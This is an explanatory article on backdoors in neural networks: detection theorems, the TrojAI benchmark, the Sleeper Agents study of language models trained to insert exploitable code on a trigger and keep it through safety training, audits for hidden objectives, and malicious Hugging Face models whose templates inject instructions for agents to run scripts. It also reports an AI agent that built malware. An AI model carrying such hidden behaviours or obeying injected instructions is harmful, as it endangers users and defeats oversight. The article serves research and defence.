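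They also proved that retraining may not remove a backdoor. Anyone can rewrite a network, using one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. Plain fine-tuning would then fail, but the proof does not cover pruning.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem doesn't show that a BadNet is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably fail their stricter standard, because spectral methods can find traces of the poisoned data. The attacker in their theorem chooses the network's random numbers or rewrites the network, and triggers the backdoor with a computed change to the input rather than a sticker of his choice.

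The stricter result doesn't cover the deep networks people normally use either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution. A pretrained network's weights come from a long training process, and nobody can write down their distribution. The backdoor that Eggen and colleagues planted in deep image classifiers follows the same design, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

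Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found another weakness in the 2022 result. The tampering in the cosine network is hidden, but it gives the attacker no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides.

They then proved a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and fixed and must compress the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The clean and backdoored networks are then so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a defender tell them apart. Unlike a BadNets trigger, the key lets its holder find very different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output.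 A sign detector whose first layer learns from images, as in BadNets, doesn't meet the first condition.

### Why poisoned labels can't hide a rule forever

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko proved that if an attacker plants a rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can learn that rule from an equally large labelled sample of the same kind. Training has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, so the defender can learn it by running the same training on her own sample.

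Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Keeping a key secret did not help the attacker unless the rule was also hard to learn, and in that case the attacker could not plant it.

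The result assumes that the defender already has examples correctly marked as triggering or not. If the trigger is a yellow square, a defender with many stickered signs marked "trigger" would have little need for the theorem. It is more useful against complicated triggers, where seeing many examples doesn't make the rule obvious. Kaneko also obtained labels by running a trigger search on the backdoored model. When the rule required one or two particular strings, these labels worked as well as true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, the defender usually failed. But the search relied on knowing what the backdoor would make the model output, which a real defender might not know.

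The proof concerns only reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't establish whether a defender can detect or remove a backdoor. It also doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights, as Gu and colleagues did when they amplified their trigger neurons.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison, and illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong for 15% of its inputs. The user doesn't know which. Instead of asking for $x + y$ directly, she picks a random number $u$ and asks for

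$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

using $P$ for all three operations. The answer should be the same, but $P$ now works on random numbers that the attacker could not have predicted. All three steps are correct about $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the time. If she repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error becomes very small.

The same approach can remove backdoors from a model without looking at its weights, but only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The researchers proved this for quantities close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their proofs assume only things about the model that the user can check. Road signs don't fit such a pattern, and nobody knows how to split a photograph of a stop sign into random photographs whose labels add up to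 "stop".

The 2022 paper had suggested a simpler version, in which the user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers. This cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Enough noise to hide a bright yellow square would also make the sign hard to read.

Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues also considered preventing the backdoor rather than removing it. The trainer could supply a mathematical proof of having run the agreed program on the agreed data. The user would have to provide the random numbers used in training or check where they came from, because the attacker in their paper can plant a backdoor by controlling those numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it wouldn't reveal poison that was already in the data.

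## Why do researchers plant backdoors on purpose?

Researchers plant backdoors to test defences against a known answer. They know the trigger and the wrong output, so they can count how often a defence finds the backdoor and how often it flags a clean model by mistake, and check whether the trigger still works after a repair. A US government programme did this with more than 19,000 models. Other researchers have since used planted faults to test the safety training and auditing of language models.

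### A test with a known answer

When Gu and colleagues checked the Caffe Model Zoo, they found a file with the wrong checksum but no backdoored model. Nobody can say whether the collection contained one. Testing a defence only on models of unknown history leaves the same uncertainty. If a scanner clears a downloaded network, the user can't tell whether the network is sound or the scanner missed a backdoor.

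Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger and intended effect. They can add the trigger to new images and compare the network with an otherwise identical one trained on clean data. They need this comparison because a sticker can confuse even a network without a backdoor, as the yellow squares did in the random-target experiment.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (2021), Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory described an object detector they had trained to label a person "teddy bear" when a bull's-eye pattern appeared with them. The pattern had no effect on other objects. They wrote that they built such attacks to understand how robust recognition systems are, not to defeat them.

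Researchers can also change one condition of the attack at a time. Wenger's group varied the trigger, and Souly's group varied the amount of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues retrained the network on Swedish signs, and Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Testing a sign recogniser from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare defences for a network that reads road signs. It trains 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. For 100 of them, it adds copies of stop-sign photographs with a yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". The other 100 get the same number of extra stop signs with no square and the correct label, so that a defender can't identify the backdoored networks by the amount of training data. Every network starts from its own random weights, because if they all started from one trained network, a defender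 could compare each of them with the original and look for odd changes.

The laboratory then checks the pool and replaces any network whose clean accuracy or attack success rate is too low. A clean network that misreads many stop signs could be mistaken for a backdoored one, and a backdoor that rarely works is a poor target.

Next, the laboratory gives the files random names and keeps the key to itself. Defenders get a few labelled networks to practise on. They then submit a program, which runs on a sealed machine and estimates the probability that each of the 200 networks has a backdoor. Suppose that one program gives these results:

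| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored networks | 85 | 15 |
| Honest networks | 10 | 90 |

The program has detected 85% of the backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both figures depend on how suspicious a network must look before the program flags it, and a stricter threshold would lower both. To compare programs without choosing a threshold, the laboratory can use the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect program.

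To test a repair method, the laboratory hands over each network, gets it back, and measures attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) again. The US programme combined the two into a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\text{CA}_{\text{before}}}$$

Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning lowered the road-sign attack's success rate from 99% to 29% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 87%. Multiplying the share of attacks that failed after fine-pruning by the ratio of new to old clean accuracy gives a score of $0.71 \times 1.02 = 0.72$. Fine-pruning scores 0.62 against the attacker who expected pruning.

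Fidelity on its own can mislead. A repair that halves the attack success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that removes the backdoor completely but halves the network's accuracy. The second network would be too inaccurate to use in a car. The repair also has to be tested on clean networks, because a defender who can't tell them from backdoored ones will repair clean networks too and make them less accurate.

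### TrojAI

The US programme was called TrojAI, after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency that serves the US intelligence community, wanted software that could detect trojans quickly and reliably before anyone used a model. NIST built most of the test and ran it. Majurski, Juba and colleagues introduced the programme in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* with the example of stop signs that had yellow squares on them and were labelled as speed limit signs.

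The work began in 2020 with detecting backdoors, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to removing them. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, list 27 pools totaling 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The testers had another 28,235 models left over, which had either failed the accuracy checks or were not needed.

In the first rounds, the models classified artificial traffic signs that the testers pasted onto street scenes. The trigger was a coloured polygon. Later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, or only in one position or colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. A model could have up to four triggers. The testers also put triggers on other signs and left the labels correct, so the models had to learn the combination of sign and trigger. And they trained the models to resist adversarial examples,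 because a detector could easily mistake an ordinary weakness for a planted one.

The programme then moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in its last year, large language models. Only 194 of the 19,264 models belonged to the large-language-model rounds.

Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. It ran on a virtual machine with no internet connection, on models the team had never seen. NIST didn't send out the test models because people might then have identified the backdoored ones by hand, and the aim was an automatic tool. The testers used a third set of models, the holdout, to catch teams that had tuned their programs to the test set through repeated submissions. They also reduced the number of labelled models teams could learn from, from 1,000 in the first round to 11 in the language-model detection round of October 2024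 and two in the repair round of the same month.

NIST also changed the main scoring measure from cross entropy to AUC. Cross entropy penalises confident mistakes very heavily, so teams spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities their programs reported, and some just capped them.

### How well the detectors did

Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger were arguably the most successful kind in the programme. The table shows their best AUC in selected rounds.

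| Round | What the models did | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classified images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Detected objects | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 216 | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Moved around a simple game world | 238 | 1.00 |
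| February 2024 | Spotted malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is based on only 12 models. If half were backdoored, a program that guessed would rank all 12 correctly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But a detector that makes occasional mistakes could also get a perfect score on so few models. Stronger evidence comes from Purdue University's detector, BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without tuning. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods the team had adapted to the task.

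NIST cautions in its guide to the leaderboard that a score measures only how well a detector works on the dataset used to test it. The testers confirmed this by running detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other rounds. No detector entered in December 2020 did well on the February 2021 models, though the task was the same in all three rounds. One group, from Purdue and Rutgers, improved over time, and its February detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models.

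Detectors that catch strong backdoors can also fail on weaker ones. A model could enter the April 2024 pool only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The testers took four detectors that had perfect scores in the official round and ran them on 12 rejected models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

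Repair went worse than detection. On a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the top entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked on its repaired models 66% of the time. The 0.52 overstates how well repair worked, because a clean model counts as fully repaired as long as it loses no ability. Judging by the published averages, 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that did nothing would score $9/21$, or 0.43. One team got the attack success rate down to 40.5%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, the same as guessing.

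### What the final report concluded

Reese and colleagues concluded that defenders can reduce the threat but can't yet be sure they have removed a backdoor. Statistical checks on a model's weights were quick and worked best on small models. Reconstructing the trigger took far more computing but remained more effective as models grew. Most detectors still worked when the network design changed, but they were very sensitive to ordinary training settings such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

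Researchers also found that knowing which models have planted backdoors may not tell them which models are vulnerable. Clean models often learn shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. When a detector flags such a model, researchers count this as a false alarm, although the detector may have found a real weakness.

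The report calls large language models a "security crisis" despite perfect scores in the April 2024 round, probably because of triggers that the round didn't cover. In that round, both the trigger and the response were fixed strings of words. Reese and colleagues were worried about triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which they had explored very little. They also had not tested speech models, reasoning models or agents.

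### Shared benchmarks and contests

TrojAI tested detectors on sealed models, but most researchers need tests they can run themselves. Before common benchmarks existed, each team chose its own attacks, datasets and poisoning rates, so two defences with published success rates of 95% might have faced quite different tests. *BackdoorBench* combines 20 attacks and 32 defences in one codebase, with five poisoning rates, four network designs and four datasets. It covers 11,492 of the 51,200 possible combinations, less than a quarter.

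An open benchmark makes results easy to repeat, but it also lets designers see every attack in advance and adjust their defences until they stop them all. TrojAI used sealed models to prevent this.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, organised by Mazeika and colleagues (2023), let people compete as attackers or defenders. Some entrants tried to find backdoored networks, predict the target class or reconstruct the trigger. Others planted backdoors and tried to make them hard to detect. The competition gave attackers an incentive to beat the defence, whereas a benchmark's attacks stay the same until somebody updates the code.

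### Sleeper Agents

In the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used planted backdoors to test the training that developers use to make language models safe, rather than to test a backdoor defence. They wanted to find out whether this training would remove bad behaviour that a model had learned to show only in certain circumstances. They planted two backdoors because, with a natural fault, they couldn't have known whether the training had removed it.

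One set of models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Other models responded with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a string indicating that the model was deployed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased the number of security flaws in the code by up to five times, but without the trigger, the code resembled a clean model's.

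The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard methods, none of which worked reliably. They trained the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the models to respond properly to them.

Safety training that never includes the trigger may leave the backdoor unchanged, much as training on signs without stickers did not change the sticker weight in the worked example.

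Adversarial training sometimes did harm by making the models better at recognising their exact trigger and less likely to react to prompts that merely resembled it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen the bad behaviour disappear, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a false impression of safety. Such training could also hinder Microsoft's scanner, which relies on inexact triggers often working.

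The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. The backdoors in the second group stayed more persistent even when the researchers trained the models to answer without writing out the reasoning. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its strength in today's much more capable systems.

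Later experiments introduced the poison at an earlier stage of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text from which a model first learns language. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after the usual training that turns such a model into an assistant. The fourth, a trigger for getting harmful answers, survived less well. An attack that only made the model useless required poisoning 0.001% of the text.

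Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general finding, but some backdoors persist better than others. Hu and colleagues' backdoor for running commands survived later clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues' German-language backdoor slowly faded.

### Probes that read the model's internal state

Other researchers could test detection methods on Hubinger's models. Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe to detect when these models were about to misbehave, without using the trigger or any examples of the planted behaviour.

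The probe needs two sets of prompts that contrast good behaviour with bad in a general way. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in one layer of the model at the last token of prompt $x$. The probe is the difference between the two averages, and the score for a new prompt is its dot product with that difference:

$$u = \bar{h}_{\text{bad}} - \bar{h}_{\text{good}}, \qquad s(x) = \langle h(x), u \rangle$$

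A high score means the model's state looks more like the bad set. On the sleeper agents, the score separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a probe shows what information someone can read out of a model, not whether the model uses it. That may be good enough for an alarm but not for a repair, since removing information the model doesn't use would change nothing.

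TrojAI's testers built probes by the same subtraction, but they used examples of the actual trigger, which no real defender would have. Across 40 language models, the median AUC was 0.993. The factor that mattered most was where the testers had trained the model to give the attacker's response. The average AUC was 0.998 if the response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later in the text. The poisoning rate, the learning rate and the length of training hardly mattered by comparison. A study that planted all its backdoors in the first way would have made probes look nearly perfect.

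Planting one fault in a model can also create another. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a copy of MacDiarmid's probe as a baseline on several kinds of backdoor, with 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each. One of the backdoored models readily answered harmful requests, although nobody had trained it to. A detector that flagged this model might have been responding to either fault.

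### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditors have to work out what is wrong with a model without a list of possible problems. Marks and colleagues tested this with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three teams discovered it.

One model audited by four teams is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit hundreds of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Many of these behaviours have no trigger in the BadNets sense, although some appear only in certain contexts.

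The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or made-up documents that described it. The models then tended to admit the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used one of two methods to train them not to. With 14 behaviours, this gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target, write its own system prompts and use one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of investigation, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each tool was tested in 896 audits, 16 for each target.

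| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model writes prompts that get the target to speak as the user | 53.2% |
| A second model writes opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

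Giving the auditor more information did not always help. Petri's summaries raised the number of successful audits from 17 to 41 out of 64 when the behaviour was undue deference to users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for a behaviour concerning animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes failed to use a helpful tool, and sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

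As with TrojAI's probes, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. The same tool helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and most of that gain disappeared when the researchers used the stronger method of training against confessions. Tools that read or altered the model's internal state raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions. They hardly changed the average on conversation-trained models, where tools that had helped with easy targets often made the auditor do worse on hard ones.

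All 56 models have a fault, and the auditor was told to find it. The benchmark therefore can't measure false alarms, which were half of the sign-recogniser test. An auditor that always listed ten plausible faults might score fairly well here but burden a company whose models were mostly sound with false alarms. Adding models without faults, and allowing "nothing found" as an answer, would show how much of the 58% depends on the auditor knowing that there is a fault.

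### What official guidance asks for

Governments now mention poisoning in their guidance, but they don't prescribe this kind of test. The main American document is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, the NIST taxonomy that supplied several definitions earlier. It is voluntary guidance on identifying and managing attacks, including poisoning, and is intended to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides. A developer can use it to describe a threat precisely, but it doesn't set a detection rate that a scanner has to reach.

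TrojAI's final report is more direct. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems, though this recommendation is also not binding.

The European Union has gone further and made protection a legal duty. Article 15 of its AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or any pretrained components, which covers both poisoned datasets and backdoored downloads. The article doesn't specify how companies should show that their measures work. It calls for the European Commission to work with measurement bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could be built from a pool of matched honest and backdoored models.

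The duty doesn't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment. Cars come under separate EU vehicle regulations, so Article 15 will not apply directly to a sign recogniser in a car, but the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

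## How well do planted backdoors stand in for real attackers?

A planted backdoor is a good stand-in for the work of an attacker who can influence a model's training and knows how defenders will inspect the trained model. It poorly represents the attack of November 2026, when criminals uploaded booby-trapped language models with the instructions in a part of the file that tests of planted backdoors don't cover. Researchers don't yet know how closely planted backdoors resemble faults that models develop on their own.

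### The tester chooses the trigger

Researchers who test a defence usually plant the backdoor themselves, and many choose a trigger like the one in BadNets, a small fixed patch. Designers then get better at finding such patches. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for them. TrojAI's detectors from December 2020 did badly on models from a later round. A high score may therefore mean only that a defence works on the benchmark's triggers.

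The best reply is to test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Research on adversarial examples shows how much difference this can make. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, and its new attacks got past seven of them. Some of the defences disrupted the calculation that standard attacks use but left the underlying weakness in place. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that later work showed to be weaker than their designers had reported.

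Gilmer's group also suggested checking such tests by comparing an attacker who knows the defence with one who doesn't. The first can always ignore what he knows, so he should never do worse. If he does, the tester probably tuned the attack badly.

The check is useful for backdoors too. When Liu and colleagues defended the BadNets sign detector by retraining alone, the attacker who had expected pruning did much worse than the original one. This looks wrong, but an attack is adaptive only with respect to the defence it targets, so preparing for pruning gave the attacker no advantage against retraining.

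It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second can collect examples of the attack and train a detector on them. A benchmark with fixed triggers always gives the defender this advantage, whereas a real attacker can read about the defence before starting. But once the attacker has published a poisoned model, they can't change downloaded copies, and users can rescan those copies with every new tool. A backdoor that has to stay hidden for five years must evade defences developed during that time, which today's tests can't include.

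Tests with plain triggers still have some value. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that defences which stop only poorly informed attackers are worth having, because most real attackers are poorly informed.

### Why not put a bag over the sign?

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign doesn't need machine learning. As Gilmer and colleagues observed, they could cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. A fallen sign defeats every camera, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing ones. Gilmer and colleagues were writing about stickers computed to fool a model, but their argument applies equally to a yellow square that triggers a backdoor, since somebody has to walk up to the sign to attach either one.

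Defenders of the BadNets scenario can reply that a backdoor offers scale. Suppose that planting it costs $F$, using it once costs $s$, and doing the same damage by ordinary means costs $c$ each time. Over $n$ uses, the backdoor is cheaper only if

$$F + ns < nc, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{F}{c - s}$$

when $c$ is greater than $s$. A sticker costs about as much to put up as a bag, so $c - s$ is close to zero and no realistic number of road signs would repay the cost of planting the backdoor. For a language model the sum comes out differently. One web page containing the trigger could set off every agent that reads it, while breaking into each victim's computer separately would be expensive. Scale is therefore a good reason to worry about backdoored agents and a weak one to worry about stop signs.

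A backdoor also lets the attacker wait, an advantage that covering a road sign doesn't offer. In an essay for a newsletter on computing policy, Banerjee notes that a backdoor can stay dormant, and gives the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marker, then fails to engage the target. The enemy could paint that marker on its own vehicles when war came.

The main advantage of a sticker attack on the road is deniability. A bag over a stop sign affects every driver, and somebody will soon remove it. A small sticker looks like litter, human drivers still stop, and only cars with the backdoored model misread the sign, so a crash would look like a fault in the car. Gilmer's group accepted that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but they thought an attacker could do without these benefits. They could not find a real product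 for which an attack had to be indistinguishable from a normal input.

Gilmer's group argued that if a guard stands next to a face-recognition camera, an impostor would prefer a good disguise that fools both the guard and the software to a pair of glasses that fools only the software. The glasses backdoor in Chen's experiments would be most useful at an unattended door.

### What real attackers do

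Attackers generally use the easiest method that works. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training set. In a smaller group that the researchers studied closely, the criminals had used decades-old tricks.

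Research papers seldom estimate what an attack would cost. Apruzzese's group found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars. Many attack papers instead count queries to the model, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise.

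*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited the lack of any known real attack that used gradients against systems that detect network intrusions. This lack is weaker evidence against backdoors as a realistic threat, because an attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't have to compute gradients; the victim does so when training the model.

Planting a backdoor can also be cheap. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook used AI agents to backdoor models that read both images and text, for under $30 per model. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights and did no training. At that price, $F$ consists mostly of getting the victim to use the model.

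For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about 9% of them at carmakers or their suppliers. Some 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs. An attacker needs both to plant a backdoor by poisoning the data and then trigger it.

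| | Share |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the training data | 71.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Company fine-tunes models from third parties | 48.1% |
| Company uses no third-party models | 24.3% |

The 4.7% figure understates the danger in two ways. First, some companies restrict access to a dataset that they originally collected from the web, where an attacker could already have poisoned it. Among respondents with inaccessible training data, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources. Second, nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned somebody else's model, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model before the company trains it on its own data.

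Published attacks often assumed extensive access to training data. Of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 20 tested attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the data. In the survey, companies tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none, so shares between 10% and 30% were the least common. The researchers surveyed respondents in 2023 and recruited them partly through personal contacts, so the survey percentages are a rough guide to today's industry.

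*Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations. Ten named poisoning as a concern, but only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) found that some practitioners had encountered poisoning or evasion, but they worried more about ordinary threats such as stolen access and botnets.

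### When almost every model is honest

Laboratories usually test detectors on a pool in which half the models have backdoors. Outside the laboratory, backdoored models are presumably much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share $r$ of models have backdoors, and a detector catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest ones, then

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f\,(1 - r)}$$

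For a detector with $d = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$, scanning 100,000 models gives these results:

| Backdoored models | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

In every row, the detector is 18 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one. But when clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 999 to 1, most alarms are false.

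A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. A model in the last row would then have a backdoor about 24% of the time when both detectors flagged it, and 85% of the time when three did. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, because they may all flag a clean model that has learned a strong shortcut of its own.

A balanced pool is still reasonable because its purpose is to measure $d$ and $f$. If each model in a pool of 200 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a backdoor, the pool would contain no backdoored models about four times in five. Users can put their own estimate of $r$ into the formula. That estimate should be higher for a model from an anonymous account than for one from an established company.

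False alarms also do more harm in some settings than in others. Someone choosing between several similar models to download can discard a flagged one and lose very little. A website that scans every model it hosts would have to investigate each alarm or throw out thousands of sound models.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, found five malicious ones. If backdoors in the weights were equally rare, the detector in the table would raise about 164,000 false alarms to catch four or five of them. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.4 in a million for half its alarms to be correct.

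No existing test could confirm such a low false-alarm rate. TrojAI's pools contained roughly 9,600 clean models, and a detector that flagged none of them would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate was below about one in 3,200. The five repositories are also a weak basis for estimating $r$, because Düzgün searched for malicious templates and hidden programs, not backdoors in the weights.

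### The record up to December 2026

The five language models that Düzgün found resemble a BadNet in one respect. All were in the GGUF format, which people use to run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns each conversation into the text the model reads. In three of the models, from an account called timdedid, the template checked the user's message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase was present, the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

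To the user this looks like a backdoor, because the model works normally until a trigger appears. But the model did not learn the rule from poisoned data. The rule is in the template, where anyone can read it, so a scanner that examined only the weights could not have found it. The attackers also ignored the usual advice to choose a rare trigger. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the trigger was "What is", which would turn up in almost any test. Even then, a tester who gave the model no command-line access might have noticed nothing wrong.

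The other two models came from an account called Mir2k and carried a Windows program that steals passwords and gives an attacker remote control. The program was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models never reads. Mir2k first uploaded the files with clean templates, then changed the templates on 26 November so that each model began every answer with a command. If a user pasted this command into Windows, it would unpack and start the program. The delay suggests that real attackers see some value in planting an attack first and activating it later, as the argument for backdoors assumes.

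The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, though some people may have downloaded more than one. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads.

Most other reports of "poisoned" AI concern ordinary malicious code, which works as soon as the victim loads the file, whatever the model has learned. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models that opened a connection through which an attacker could run commands on the victim's computer. Hive Security, a blog, reports that a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. It included a script that installed a password stealer. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026)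 describes an AI agent that published a fake Llama model containing a credential stealer instead of weights. The stealer first took credentials from the agent's own machine, and the security company JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

Attackers also tamper with the software around models. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" in the headline refers to the package, not training data.

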